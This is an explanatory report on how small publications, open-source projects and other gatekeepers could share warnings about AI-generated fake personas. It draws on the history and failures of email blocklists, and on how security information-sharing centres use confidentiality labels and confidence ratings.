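# How small institutions can share warnings about suspected AI fraud without building an unaccountable blacklist

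## The problem small gatekeepers face, and what counts as AI fraud

Gatekeepers decide who gets published, hired, funded, admitted or allowed to contribute. They include the editor of a small magazine, the volunteers who maintain a piece of open-source software, a college admissions office and a firm where one person handles recruitment. Language models now write fluent pitches, essays, résumés and computer code at almost no cost, and some of this material is submitted in the names of invented people. A gatekeeper who catches an invented applicant could warn others, but if a warning is mistaken, an honest person could lose work or a college place without ever learning why.

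On April 7, 2026, the Mississippi Free Press, a nonprofit news outlet, published an opinion column about the gig economy by an outside contributor. Opinion editor Kevin Edwards had noticed nothing unusual in the text, but he grew suspicious when the writer sent an invoice under another name. Edwards wrote in *We Unknowingly Published an AI Column by a Fake Author* that none of the social media links in the writer's email signature worked and that the headshot was AI-generated. He then searched for the writer's name together with a company from the résumé and found another editor who had dealt with the same writer and discovered the deception before publishing anything.

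If the two editors had been in touch, Edwards would probably never have run the column. When he rechecked recent submissions from new authors, he found a batch of AI-generated columns under other names, apparently from outside the country, and he pulled three more from the schedule because they showed similar signs. A persona is the name, biography, picture and accounts that someone uses to approach a gatekeeper, and an operator is the person or group behind one or more personas. Edwards could count the personas but could not tell how many operators were behind them.

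The year before, a warning did spread. In early August 2025 Jacob Furedi, who runs Dispatch, a small subscription publication for long-form reporting, received a pitch from a freelancer called Margaux Blanchard. It was about Gravemont, a former mining town in Colorado that had supposedly become a secretive training ground for death investigators. The idea suited Dispatch well, but the town does not exist. Furedi asked to see the public records requests that Blanchard claimed to have made, got no answer on that point, and took his suspicion to Press Gazette, a British trade paper for journalists. Press Gazette's report, *Wired and Business Insider remove ‘AI-written’ freelance articles* (Tobitt, 2025), traced the byline to at least six publications. The articles named many people who had left no trace online.

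Business Insider took down two essays two and a half hours after Press Gazette raised the question, and Cone Magazine acted within hours. Index on Censorship, SFGate and Naked Politics followed. The sixth outlet, Wired, had withdrawn its article in May with a note that mentioned only its editorial standards. Tobitt's *Wired says ‘AI-written’ story did not have ‘proper fact-check process’* reported that Wired's managers gave the real reason after the Press Gazette story appeared. Blanchard could not supply the details that Wired's payment system required and insisted on PayPal or a check. Two AI detectors classed the copy as probably human, and only a closer look at the story exposed it.

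For about three months, only Wired had the most useful facts about Blanchard. Other editors had pieces of evidence too. A section editor at a well-known magazine had turned Blanchard down with a made-up example of what the magazine wanted, and Blanchard had replied promising to speak to the invented person in it. Another editor had received two scholarly papers with Blanchard's name in place of the real authors' names. Each published article made Blanchard's next pitch more credible, and this editor admitted to Tobitt's readers that he might have believed the pitch if he had first seen bylines in respectable outlets.

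Furedi's warning led Business Insider to search its archive and delete at least 34 more essays under 13 other bylines, the oldest from April 2024, according to The Daily Beast's *Top News Site Deletes Dozens of Articles After AI Scam Probe*. The editor-in-chief attributed the removals to "concerns about the authors' identity or veracity" in a staff memo published in *Business Insider EIC* (Roush, 2025). Those are two different accusations, and readers of the published names cannot tell which applies to whom. One byline is also the name of a living author, who claims that others have used his identity.

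### AI fraud and AI use

AI fraud is the use of AI to deceive a gatekeeper about identity, credentials, authorship or facts in order to gain something. Blanchard's operator fits this definition, because they posed as a journalist and offered editors fake interviewees, and at least two outlets paid. Using AI is not fraud by itself, so a scientist who has a chatbot smooth the English of a paper she wrote, and doesn't hide it, is not committing fraud.

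Editors disagree about where acceptable use of AI ends, and in August 2026 two newspapers reached opposite verdicts within two weeks. The Financial Times added a note to the top of a published column on US tariffs by the Harvard economist Ricardo Hausmann, saying that he had used AI to condense a longer draft and that the paper's code prohibits AI in the writing process. The Wall Street Journal had run a column by the hedge fund billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller, who told the interviewer in NOTUS's *Billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller’s WSJ Op-Ed Criticizing Bessent Was Written With AI*, "of course I used AI". Paul Gigot, the Journal's opinion editor, defended the piece. He cared about whether it made the author's own argument and whether the author had the standing to make it.

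The amount of machine writing does not explain the difference. Tobitt's *AI in journalism* (2026) reports that the detector Pangram rated Hausmann's column 79% AI and Druckenmiller's 100%. The newspaper that objected therefore had the less machine-written column. The Journal also has no single rule. Gigot does not let his own staff use AI to draft columns, according to Talking Biz News' *Much ado about artificial intelligence*. The newsroom, which is separate from his section, has a different policy, according to Axios' *Stanley Druckenmiller makes AI writing a billionaire flex* (2026).

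Both men are who they claim to be and have had the careers they claim. If the Financial Times had sent other editors a notice that Hausmann "broke AI rules", the Journal's opinion desk would have been warned about something it allows. Breaking one institution's rule is therefore no basis for warning another. The contributor may not have known about the rule. In March 2026 the Australian site Crikey removed four articles by a writer who had used ChatGPT to proofread and to suggest subheadings, and its editor conceded that nobody had sent her the guidelines beforehand. Four months later the publisher of Marie Claire Australia saw no breach of policy when a reporter used AI to refine wording.

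Authorship is the one area where AI use is hard to distinguish from fraud. In Columbia Journalism Review's *Fake Caroline*, Tom Zeller Jr., who runs the science magazine Undark, describes how his staff now make freelancers tick a box confirming that they have read and understood a ban on AI-generated text. A writer who ticks it and submits generated text anyway comes close to deception. A writer who then claims, when asked directly, to have written every word is deceiving the editor. That false answer would be worth reporting to another editor, but they would learn very little from the AI use itself.

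Open-source software shows how quickly a warning about AI use would become outdated. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, used to pay rewards for reports of security flaws. They stopped at the start of February 2026, after AI-written reports had pushed the valid share down to about 5% in 2025. By April the share of confirmed vulnerabilities was back at 15 to 16%, at least as high as before the surge in AI-written reports, although almost every report now showed signs of AI help, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a post on daniel.haxx.se, the blog of curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg. In October Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, rejected the advice to disregard such reports, because they are typically accurate. A list of AI-using reporters started in 2025 would by then have included nearly everyone who was helping the project. When a surge of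 AI-aided code changes strained the team that autumn, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, announced a limit of two open proposals per contributor, with or without AI, which is a rule about conduct that anyone can follow.

### Why small gatekeepers are exposed

Entry cost is the money, time or proof a newcomer must provide before gatekeepers treat them like a known person. For a long time, the work of writing a plausible pitch or patch was an entry cost, and small institutions relied on it without having to think about it. They had little else to rely on, since an opinion section may have one editor and a software project a few volunteers, with no fraud team. Scholarly publishers can pool some of their checks through the STM Integrity Hub. Wired has a research desk, but Blanchard's story still got through because it skipped the usual fact-check.

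Small gatekeepers also see only their own inboxes. On January 21, 2026, three editors at The Tyee, a Canadian news site, received three nearly identical pitches within three minutes, under three names. The pattern was obvious because the editors work together, but at three different newsrooms each pitch would have looked merely bland. *Who's Sending AI Scam Story Pitches to Newsrooms?* (Krichel, 2026) describes a pitch that got further at the National Observer, another Canadian outlet. Its editor, Jimmy Thomson, assigned a story on short-term rentals to an unknown freelancer and dropped it when the draft arrived with no characters and no named sources. He learned only afterwards that a published Washington Post investigation had already linked the freelancer's name to retracted articles.

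The amount of AI fraud is hard to estimate because most available figures count either AI-made material in general or only the cases that somebody caught. Business Insider, which publishes around 70,000 articles a year, removed roughly 40 essays over about sixteen months. That is a tiny share of its output, but all the removed pieces were first-person essays, and the rate among those must be higher.

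In open source, the volume of submissions is clearer than the intent behind them. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimated in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* that a popular project used to get two or three bug reports a week, and that some now get hundreds at once. If each takes a maintainer two hours, the low end of his range, a hundred reports take five working weeks. In *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026) studied 294 projects with over two million proposed code changes and issues. They compared actual acceptance rates with a projection of what the rates would have been without the change that began around 2025. Maintainers accepted changes from one-time contributors 18.18% less often than projected. Worse code may explain part of that drop. Some of it may also come from tired reviewers who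 have stopped giving strangers a chance, which would hurt honest beginners.

Applications to journals, colleges and employers also take less effort to produce than to check. But the rates from magazines and software do not apply to these institutions, because an operator who wants a salary or student aid has more to gain than one who wants a $230 essay fee, and an employer or a college can demand documents that an editor never sees.

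### Signals, blocklists and blacklists

A signal is a dated, sourced report of what one gatekeeper observed, passed to others as a reason to check. Edwards, for example, could have reported in two lines that in April 2026 a named contributor sent an invoice in a different name, along with a headshot that appeared to be AI-generated. Indicators are the details in a signal that others can check, such as an email address, a payment account, an image or a passage of reused text. The gatekeeper who gets the signal, called the receiver, still has to look and decide. Furedi's tip worked this way. Press Gazette verified it before asking anyone to act, and most of the outlets then examined their own articles.

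With a blocklist, receivers hand over more of the decision. They refuse or filter based on a shared list, and the list operator, who maintains it, decides what to add and remove. Some open-source projects already have the software for one. The programmers of Ghostty, a terminal program, use a tool called Vouch to control who may contribute. Vouch's documentation on Ecosyste.ms explains that a project can set it to read other projects' lists of "vouched" and "denounced" users. In February 2026, a programmer called rosslazer posted *A reputation index from mitchellh's Vouch trust files* on the forum Hacker News, presenting a crawler that gathers Vouch lists from across GitHub, the main site for hosting code, and computes a score for each person in them. Maintainers who had only meant to record whom they trusted in their own project were now contributing to a general rating.

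A blocklist becomes an unaccountable blacklist when it has these marks:

- Nobody tells the people on it that they are there.
- They cannot see the criteria for listing or the evidence against them.
- They cannot appeal.
- Entries do not drop off with time.

The remedy for the last two is delisting, the removal of an entry by expiry, by correction or on appeal. An editor's memory can have all four marks even if nobody has written a list. After an impostor sold a story to Science under the name of the freelance journalist Caroline Williams, the real Williams wondered in Columbia Journalism Review how many editors had her on a mental "do not touch" list.

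### The case for sharing and the case against

One argument for sharing warnings is that catching a persona takes an editor hours, and at present the effort usually protects only that editor's outlet while the operator moves on to the next. A single tip from Furedi led five outlets to remove Blanchard's work and prompted the search that found the other Business Insider essays. Banks and power companies have long exchanged security warnings through information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs), which are membership bodies for firms in one sector. Sharing might also help honest newcomers, because an editor warned about a specific persona has less reason to turn away every unknown writer. Neither Thomson nor Nicholas Hune-Brown, who edits the Toronto magazine The Local and also dealt with a fabricating freelancer, has put out an open call for pitches since, and both now rely on writers they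 already know.

Opponents of sharing warnings worry first about false positives, where an honest person or submission is flagged as fraudulent. How often that happens depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all submissions or applicants that really are fraudulent, and few small institutions know theirs. Collateral listing can also harm people who did nothing but share an address, host, name or institution with a suspect. A fraudster can drop an exposed name the same day, while a freelancer has to keep working under theirs. Accusations also change as they are repeated. Edwards wrote that the writer's social media links were dead or nonexistent, and within weeks Plagiarism Today's *Mississippi Publication Accidentally Publishes AI Article* (2026) reported that the people he had corresponded with were dead or nonexistent. Institutions can also get much of the protection without sharing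 warnings. A video call, a payment check and a look at two of the named sources would have stopped most of these personas. Edwards has chosen to recruit freelancers through local networks, which requires no list of suspects but makes it harder for unknown writers from elsewhere to get work.

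## What email blocklists achieved and how they went wrong

Email administrators have shared lists of suspected spammers since 1997. The lists stopped a great deal of spam, but they also blocked people who had never sent any, sometimes by mistake and sometimes on purpose. This led to arguments much like those editors and admissions officers would have over a list of suspected impostors.

### How a DNS blocklist works

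Most email blocklists run on the domain name system (DNS), the internet directory that computers normally use to turn a name into a numeric IP address. *DNS Blacklists and Whitelists* (Levine, 2010) describes the method. The list operator publishes a DNS entry for each suspect address. The entry's name is the address with its numbers in reverse order, followed by the list's own domain name, so the entry for 192.0.2.99 begins 99.2.0.192. Each entry contains a code, by convention 127.0.0.2, and often a short reason for the listing.

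When a computer connects to deliver mail, the receiving server reverses that computer's address and looks it up in the directory. If there is no entry, the address is not on the list. If a code comes back, the server's owner decides whether the server refuses the connection, adds points to a spam score that also depends on other evidence, or ignores the result. When the server refuses, it often includes the reason text in the error message it sends back to the sender.

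Mail servers commonly check several lists in turn and refuse a message at the first match, so a server that uses five lists can wrongly refuse mail because of a mistake on any one of them. List operators can use different codes for different kinds of entry, such as one for a known spammer and another for a hijacked computer. According to Levine, most servers treat every code alike, so they refuse the mail whichever code the entry has.

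### From the first list to Spamhaus

Dave Rand and Paul Vixie, two internet engineers, started the first public blocklist in 1997 with addresses that had sent them spam or done other things they objected to. They first distributed it to routers, which dropped all traffic from the listed addresses, and then through DNS, which suited the many administrators who only wanted to block mail. Their company, the Mail Abuse Prevention System (MAPS), ran the list, which became known as the Realtime Blackhole List (RBL).

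*Overview of Best Email DNS-Based List (DNSBL) Operational Practices* (Lewis and Sergeant, 2012) credits this list with a major impact on spammers who sent from fixed addresses. Those spammers then began sending through other people's machines. The easiest to use were open relays, mail servers that passed on messages from anyone to anyone, which had been a normal setup until spammers abused them. New lists of open relays followed, and most of their entries were organisations whose mail servers spammers were misusing.

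One of these lists was ORBS, run by Alan Brown. Vixie recalled on a mailing list that Brown had first called it the DorkSlayers RBL, and changed the name after Vixie complained that people were sending MAPS hate mail about sites on Brown's list. People who were blocked could not always tell whose list they were on. Wagner (2002) reported in *ORBZ Demise Resurrects Spam Debate* that ORBS broke up after a court case in New Zealand and that three successors followed. One of them, ORBZ, closed in March 2002. Bob Bevill, a Texas internet provider who had relied on it, told Wagner that within a day spam was delaying his customers' regular mail, and that he was switching to Spamhaus. One provider's experience is thin evidence, but it suggests how much unwanted mail a list could block.

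Michelle Sullivan founded SORBS in Australia in 2001, also to list open relays. heise's *Blocked out* recounts that spammers had long since moved to networks of hijacked computers and free email accounts by the time SORBS's last owner, the security company Proofpoint, switched it off on June 5, 2024. ORDB, another successor to ORBS, had closed in December 2006. Its volunteers said in a farewell notice, preserved in *Status of relays.ordb.org* (2007), that listing open relays was no longer the most effective way to stop spam because spammers had changed their tactics.

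Lewis and Sergeant counted more than 700 public lists in 2012. Iverson, a former list maintainer who keeps a public record of dead lists, now says of the field, "Once there were many, now there are few." Spamhaus is the most prominent survivor. It grew as MAPS declined, partly because MAPS had spent years in lawsuits, had begun to require a contract or payment from its users, and had lost support over how it used its list.

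### How the lists went wrong

Graham (2005), a programmer and essayist, accused MAPS in *The Destiny of Blacklists* of deliberately listing servers that it knew had sent no spam. By his account, when MAPS suspected one customer of a hosting company, it would list the company's own mail server. This blocked mail for every other customer on that server, and the company could end their complaints only by dropping the suspect. Graham rejected the phrase "collateral damage" because the harm to bystanders was what put pressure on the company.

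By Graham's account, most administrators left MAPS for the Spamhaus Block List (SBL), which Spamhaus had created to list only real spammers. Filters that relied on the SBL then began to mark any message containing the address of Graham's website as spam, because Spamhaus had listed an address shared by thousands of Yahoo stores after accusing two of the sites of spamming. John Reid of Spamhaus had told Graham that it listed an entire host only when the host made clear that it would keep serving spammers, and that such hosts took on honest customers as camouflage. Graham was harmed by the listing and so not a neutral source, but Reid's description hardly fits Yahoo.

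Another list, SPEWS, escalated its blocks in set steps. A message in NANOG's *williams spamhaus blacklist*, a 2003 thread among North American network engineers, described them. The operator blocks the single offending address, then the smallest range around it, then the internet provider's whole range, and finally the mail servers of the company that supplies the provider's connection. A reply said that SPEWS worked this way and that the SBL did not extend its listings to neighboring addresses.

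Some readers of the programmers' forum Slashdot defended collateral listing in the discussion *Osirusoft Blacklists The World*. One, replying to a post by NSXDavid, argued that a provider with 5,000 customers who can't email their families will soon get rid of a spammer or two. Others said that narrow listings had failed because careless providers kept moving their spammers to new addresses. Nobody offered figures, though the method probably did work on providers who cared about their customers. A critic answered that SPEWS let the people who hated spam most shift the burden of fighting it onto people who minded it less. The equivalent for gatekeepers would be refusing every applicant from one college until it expelled a suspect.

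Some list operators listed the addresses of people who had insulted them. Lewis and Sergeant, who report this practice, saw nothing inherently wrong with it as long as the operator disclosed it. But disclosure does little for the person listed, because the receiving server gets the same code for an insult as for a million spam messages. Other operators charged a fee for removal or demanded a donation to charity, which Lewis and Sergeant thought came dangerously close to extortion. Even an honest operator who charges a fee earns money from false positives, and the people most willing to pay are those with a real business to protect.

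Entries also outlived their cause. In December 2016 a company found that over 400 of the 1,024 addresses it had bought were already on SORBS, according to the subject line of the thread *We bought a /22 and +400 IPs are listed in SORBS* (see Hodger, 2016). The company had inherited someone else's record. Removal can also depend on a third party. According to Spamhaus' *Frequently asked questions*, a request for removal from the SBL must come from the internet provider, so a blocked customer first has to persuade the provider to write.

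The most dramatic failures came when lists shut down. Joe Jared ran Osirusoft, a popular service that combined several lists. In August 2003 attackers flooded its servers with traffic. NSXDavid, whose site had been listed that day, had no means of appeal and reached Jared by phone. Jared told him that everyone needed to stop using the service and that he would list "the world", which he apparently did that evening. This takes only a wildcard, a single entry that matches every address, and any server that relies on the list then refuses all mail. *Status of relays.osirusoft.com* (2025) explains that SpamAssassin, a widely used spam filter, had consulted Osirusoft automatically. Some of the administrators who lost mail may never have known they were using it.

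ORDB's case was stranger because the list had shut down fifteen months earlier. On March 25, 2008, its servers began to report every address as an open relay, and many filters still queried ORDB by default. Siles (2008), in *ORDB.org blocklisting all IP addresses*, showed the error message from a mail server that refused a message from Gmail as a result. Lewis and Sergeant explain that list operators usually did this to force administrators to remove a dead list from their settings and so stop the queries. A list can be closed more gently. In *SORBS is gone*, Sullivan (2024) announced that SORBS would empty its entries and park its domain on dedicated servers. But forgotten settings are still a danger. Spamhaus warned people who queried its free lists from Oracle's network that they risked having all their email blocked after April 15, 2026, unless they changed their setup.

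Spammers also learned to frame innocent senders. In September 2003 they sent spam with forged sender addresses at Compu.net, an internet provider that ran its own blocklist. *Another DNS blacklist is taken down* (Shore, 2003) reported that some administrators believed the forgeries and blocked the provider. In a statement carried by CircleID, an internet industry site, the provider reported more than 12,000 bounced messages and several hundred abuse complaints in a week, along with threats. It shut its list to protect its business. A list of suspect writers would be open to the same trick, since anyone can pitch a fabricated story under a real journalist's name.

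### The reply that a list is only an opinion

List operators have answered most of these complaints the same way. An ORDB volunteer told Wagner, "We provide a list for people to use, we do not force them". Lewis and Sergeant likewise argue that publishing a list expresses an opinion, that a list nobody uses blocks nothing, and that whoever runs the receiving server remains responsible for what it refuses. Server owners are entitled to refuse mail, and they can switch lists, as many did when they left MAPS.

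The reply assumes that receivers choose a list and then judge its entries. SpamAssassin's users and the administrators still querying ORDB in 2008 had often not chosen a list, because somebody else had set the default. Those who did choose rarely looked at single entries. A former MAPS employee wrote on Spam Resource, a blog about email, that companies took MAPS's advice "often without review of individual listings". He also worried that if fewer people used the RBL, it would have less clout to make listed companies change their ways. MAPS was therefore doing more than offering an opinion, because it relied on its users' combined refusals to put pressure on those companies.

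The reply is weakest when most receivers use the same list. Suppose that 1,000 honest freelancers each depend on the same twelve magazines, and that each magazine, judging independently, wrongly refuses 2% of them. About 215 freelancers will be refused by at least one magazine, but only one or two will be refused by three or more. Now suppose that all twelve magazines instead refuse anyone on a shared list that wrongly includes 2% of the freelancers. There are still 240 wrong refusals, but they all fall on the same twenty people, who are refused by every magazine. Each magazine refuses no more honest freelancers than before, and can truthfully say that it made its own decision to use the list.

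Email has partly avoided this because administrators mix sources. Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues surveyed 65 network administrators for *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse* (2020). Of these, 85% used outside blocklists and 59% used lists to block traffic directly. They used an average of two paid lists and ten public ones. APNIC's summary of the survey, *Reduce the effects of NAT for your IP blocklists* (2020), adds that 70% typically used a list they had curated themselves. The respondents were volunteers from engineers' mailing lists, who probably take more care than most administrators.

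Iverson now tells visitors that most blocklists no longer determine by themselves whether a message arrives. Spamhaus may be an exception. *Which mailbox providers use Spamhaus listings to block email*, from the email-delivery vendor Suped, cites error messages and support material from Microsoft and Comcast that tie blocks to Spamhaus data, but describes the case as unproven for Gmail, Apple and Yahoo. A business whose customers mostly use Microsoft's mail service gains little if other providers decide differently. Small magazines, unlike mail providers, have no traffic data of their own to weigh against an entry, so a shared list might be nearly all the evidence they had.

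### What the measurements found

Early comparisons showed mainly that lists disagreed. *Blacklists Compared* (2005), from the San Diego Supercomputer Center, checked 37,693 addresses that had connected to mail servers against the known public lists. The list with the most matches flagged about 60% of them, SORBS 44% and the main combined Spamhaus list 42%, while most of the lists taken together flagged 86%. Whether a sender was flagged therefore depended heavily on which list the receiver had picked. The figures cannot show which lists were right, because nobody had established which of the addresses were really sending spam.

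Deri and Fusco (2023), in *Evaluating IP Blacklists Effectiveness*, used a better measure. They monitored an Italian service provider, a university in northern Europe and servers in the Netherlands for three weeks in early 2023. On the first two networks, they counted a remote computer as a scanner, meaning one that searches for weak points, if in one day it contacted at least 128 local addresses that never send anything. Legitimate visitors have no reason to do that. The best of six free lists contained 50.5% of the scanners that reached the service provider and 14.6% of those that reached the university. Adding the next two lists raised those figures to only 50.9% and 14.7%, even though the lists had few entries in common.

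The same study contains the strongest evidence in favour of the lists. When Deri and Fusco checked addresses whose traffic showed at most minor problems, they found none on any of the lists, and they concluded that the list operators preferred missing attackers to accusing the innocent. Sharing could also help, since 70% of the scanners seen at the university turned up at the service provider within two weeks. But the test for false positives looked only at how each address behaved. If forty households share an address with one hijacked laptop, the listing counts as correct, even though a receiver who acts on it shuts out all forty.

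Ramanathan and colleagues checked public blocklists for addresses that several people use at once and addresses that pass from one customer to the next. They followed 151 lists for 83 days in 2019 and 2020 and saw about 2.2 million listed addresses. To find shared addresses, they sent messages to users of the file-sharing network BitTorrent and counted an address as shared when two or more users answered from it at the same time. To find reassigned addresses, they used logs from small measuring devices that volunteers keep at home and identified areas where addresses changed daily. They found 29,700 shared and 22,700 reassigned addresses on the lists. Around 60% of the lists had at least one shared address, and 53% had at least one reassigned address.

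The harm was limited for most of the people affected. The researchers detected only two users per address on 68.5% of the shared addresses, and list operators removed reassigned addresses after three days on average, compared with nine for all listed addresses. In the worst cases, they found 78 users behind one address, and some entries lasted 44 days. Both figures are minimums. The method misses anyone who doesn't use BitTorrent, and the second observation period lasted only 44 days, so those entries may have lasted much longer.

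The measuring devices were mostly in Europe and North America, and newer data show that address sharing is more common elsewhere. Hsu, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses*, analysed request logs from a company that delivers web content worldwide. One household's traffic is irregular, but the combined traffic of many households follows a smooth daily curve, so the researchers labelled an address as massively shared if its traffic followed such a curve. In tests, this took roughly 50 to 100 subscribers. In July 2025 these addresses made up 1.6% of active IPv4 addresses (the older, still common type) but carried 41.1% of IPv4 traffic. Their share of traffic was 29% in Europe, 32% in North America and over half in Africa and Asia, reaching 83% in Nigeria and 97% in Somalia.

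Hsu and colleagues measured how many subscribers share an IP address, not how often blocklists make errors, but their figures show who would be wrongly blocked. If a hundred subscribers share one address and a receiver blocks it because of one of them, the other ninety-nine are blocked for nothing they did, and they are far more likely to live in a poorer country than in a rich one. Gatekeepers who used the address behind a pitch or an application as an indicator of fraud would therefore learn little about the writer. They would also do the most harm to honest writers from poorer countries, who already find it hard to get a first assignment.

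### From addresses to people

Some of what email administrators learned applies easily to warnings about people. It helps to give a reason for each entry, whether the entry is an address or a byline, and to treat a match as one piece of evidence among several. Listing a whole host to put pressure on it fails for people as it did for Yahoo's shopkeepers, because most of those it harms have done nothing wrong.

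Mistakes on email blocklists were also easier to survive because a blocked company can usually get a new address by changing providers, without its customers knowing. Ramanathan and colleagues warn, however, that a new address may be expensive or impossible for some users to get. A freelancer wrongly named on a list of people can't switch to a new name in the same way, although the operator of an invented persona can.

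A blocked email sender often receives an error message that names the list. But a writer whose pitch goes unanswered can't tell whether the editor saw a shared warning or was just busy, so errors on a list of people could last for years without complaint.

Spam is also frequent enough to keep producing new evidence. Lewis and Sergeant point out that many list operators can remove an address as soon as somebody asks, because their systems will catch it again almost at once if the spam continues. Someone accused of faking a résumé may not apply anywhere for months, and a lack of new reports in that time doesn't show whether the accusation was true. Disputes over people would therefore depend mostly on what each side says. Disputes over addresses are already hard to settle. A contributor to NANOG in 2025 remarked that everyone on a blocklist insists the listing is a mistake, which makes the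 occasional real mistake hard to recognise.

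## How security information-sharing organisations work

An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) relies more on human judgment than an email blocklist does. Security staff at the member firms report what they have seen, the center passes the reports on to the other members, and each firm decides what to do about them.

### Where ISACs came from

The idea comes from the White House's *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-63* of May 22, 1998. In it, President Clinton told officials to encourage the companies that run power, banking, telecommunications and similar services to set up their own center, which would gather reports of attacks, remove sensitive details and pass on warnings. Joining would be voluntary, and the companies would decide how the center worked. Clinton suggested borrowing from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, and wanted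 a center that did not regulate or police anyone. Firms had reason to prefer this, since a bank that reports a break-in also reveals a weakness in its security.

Clinton also ordered studies of unsolved problems, including whether companies could be held liable for what they shared, and the risk that pieces of information that look harmless separately would be unwise to disclose together. A shared list of suspicious applicants raises both problems.

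The directive described a single center, but industries built a separate one for each sector. The financial firms' center, FS-ISAC, came first. In early 2000 an existing coordinating center became the ISAC for telecommunications, according to NSTAC, a committee that advises the president on that industry.

### What a member signs, pays, sends and receives

A bank that joins FS-ISAC signs a membership agreement that incorporates FS-ISAC's *Operating Rules*. It must keep what it reads confidential, even after leaving FS-ISAC, and must report at once when an employee with access departs. Regulators generally cannot enter the members' channels. The rules also prohibit using FS-ISAC to recommend a coordinated boycott of a company, and each member decides for itself how the information affects its purchases. Editors could similarly tell one another what a contributor sent them without agreeing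 to refuse that person.

Fees depend on a member's size. RH-ISAC, the center for retail and hospitality firms, lists fees in *Become a Member* that range from $550 for companies with revenue under $100 million to $44,000 for those above $20 billion, so one of the largest members pays as much as 80 of the smallest. CI-ISAC, an Australian center for critical infrastructure, charges its smallest members $1,500 in 2026 and gives non-profits a discount of 15 to 30%. Ten small magazines paying $550 each would raise $5,500, which might pay an analyst for a month.

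FS-ISAC members may report suspicious network activity, attempted fraud, break-ins and lessons from past incidents. They should report what happened to them or to another firm in the sector. A news article belongs in the members' chat, not in a report, unless the member can connect it to an event at its own firm. This rule makes it harder for one rumor to produce several reports.

In return, members get alerts, longer analyses, a secure chat, regular calls about current threats and, depending on what they pay, a feed their software can read. US banks and credit unions with less than $1 billion in assets can choose to receive only the critical alerts.

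### One warning, from report to delivery

Suppose someone posing as a supplier emails a regional bank and asks it to send future payments to a new account. The bank's analyst enters a description of the emails in FS-ISAC's alert system, along with the web domain they came from.

Software first confirms that the report came from a member. It then extracts the indicators, in this case the domain, and looks them up in earlier reports and outside databases. An FS-ISAC analyst assesses the report, and the alert goes to groups of members chosen by region, membership tier or interest. The alert does not name the bank unless the bank has explicitly agreed. Other banks can search their own mail for the domain and block it if they find the same trick.

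The anonymity protects the reporting bank but not the domain's owner. FS-ISAC's rules have no step for telling the owner, who could be a small business whose website somebody hijacked. A separate policy covers personal data, but the procedure was designed for machines and criminals, and a group that reports on named writers would have to add a step for telling them.

Anonymity also prevents receivers from asking the reporting bank questions or seeing whether two alerts came from the same source, though FS-ISAC's staff can do both. In a group of ten editors, the others would often guess who had sent an anonymous report, so anonymity would prevent questions while providing little secrecy.

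### The Traffic Light Protocol

Senders mark each warning with a label that sets how far receivers may share it. The labels come from the *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, published by the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association of security teams. The current version, 2.0, dates from August 2022 and has four labels, one with a stricter variant.

| Label | Who may see the information | How a gatekeeper might use it |
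|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who received it | An unconfirmed suspicion about a named writer, mentioned in a call |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the receiver's organisation who need to know | A report with a payment account or a private email address |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and the organisation's clients who need to know | A report to a publisher that runs checks for several journals |
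| TLP:GREEN | The receiver's wider community, but not through public channels | A description of a new trick, without names |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | A published correction or news story |

The sender can add further limits, and a receiver who wants to share more widely must ask the sender first. "Clients" means people who receive security services from the organisation. A small magazine has none, so the two AMBER labels mean the same thing for it. "Community" means the cybersecurity community unless the sender defines it, so an editor who uses GREEN should write down which community they mean.

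Organisations have different rules for unlabelled information. The *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022) from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, tells listeners to treat anything a speaker leaves unlabelled as CLEAR, meaning they may repeat it to anyone. FS-ISAC treats unlabelled information as AMBER. CISA suggests that a chat group set its own default in a pinned message. This is an easy safeguard for a group that discusses people, because someone will eventually forget the label.

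When a firm sends an ISAC a report marked AMBER, the center's managers may share it with members, but members may not pass it to other members who did not receive it. If the report is marked AMBER+STRICT, the managers also need the sender's permission to share it.

The labels have no legal force, as CISA states, and they do not override laws such as those on public records. A member who breaks them risks expulsion if the membership agreement provides for it, while a few editors in a chat group can rely only on each other's good faith. The labels also limit only who may see a warning, so a receiver can obey TLP:RED and still quietly refuse everyone the warning names. A separate set of labels, the Permissible Actions Protocol, covers what receivers may do with the information. MISP's *Best Practices in Threat Intelligence*, a guide from the project behind a widely used sharing program, lists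 it last of the four labels that every shared item should have, after the TLP label, a confidence rating and a note of where the information came from. For warnings about people, permitted use should rank much higher.

### Confidence ratings

MISP is free, open-source software that many sharing groups use to store and exchange indicators. It includes the Admiralty scale, an old military system that separately rates the reliability of the source, from A to F, and the credibility of the information, from 1 to 6. F and 6 mean that the rater cannot judge.

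The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, recommends rating the source and the information separately so that analysts can judge the information regardless of who supplied it. For example, a respected editor who repeats conference gossip might be rated B as a source, but the gossip might be rated 5. An unknown editor who attaches an invoice with the wrong name on it is rated F, but the invoice might be rated 2. With only one rating, the respected editor's reputation could make up for the missing evidence.

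MISP also advises giving a report one overall confidence level, then lowering it for weak indicators, such as a legitimate website that attackers have hijacked. In a report about a persona, an unusual payment account might deserve high confidence and a common surname very little. Ratings also let people share doubtful information, which recipients can filter out if they don't want it. This is useful for web domains but risky for named people, because even a low-confidence report is an accusation, and the rating can easily get lost when somebody repeats it.

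### Records of who else has seen an indicator

MISP lets members mark an indicator as seen. In early versions, this count could only go up, and MISP (2017) described complaints that users couldn't report a false positive and that indicators never expired. According to *Sightings*, a manual page from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer emergency team, each indicator now has three counts: how often people have seen it doing harm, how often they have called it a false positive, and how many expiry dates organisations have given it. Each organisation can set only one expiry date, but a user can record any number of sightings, so ten sightings may come from one person.

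Counting reports works less well for people than for malicious domains. Each bank that reports the same malicious domain adds evidence that somebody is attacking banks, but a freelancer's email address may turn up at ten magazines just because the freelancer is looking for work. A group of editors should count only cases in which someone found evidence of deception first-hand, and should record who found it.

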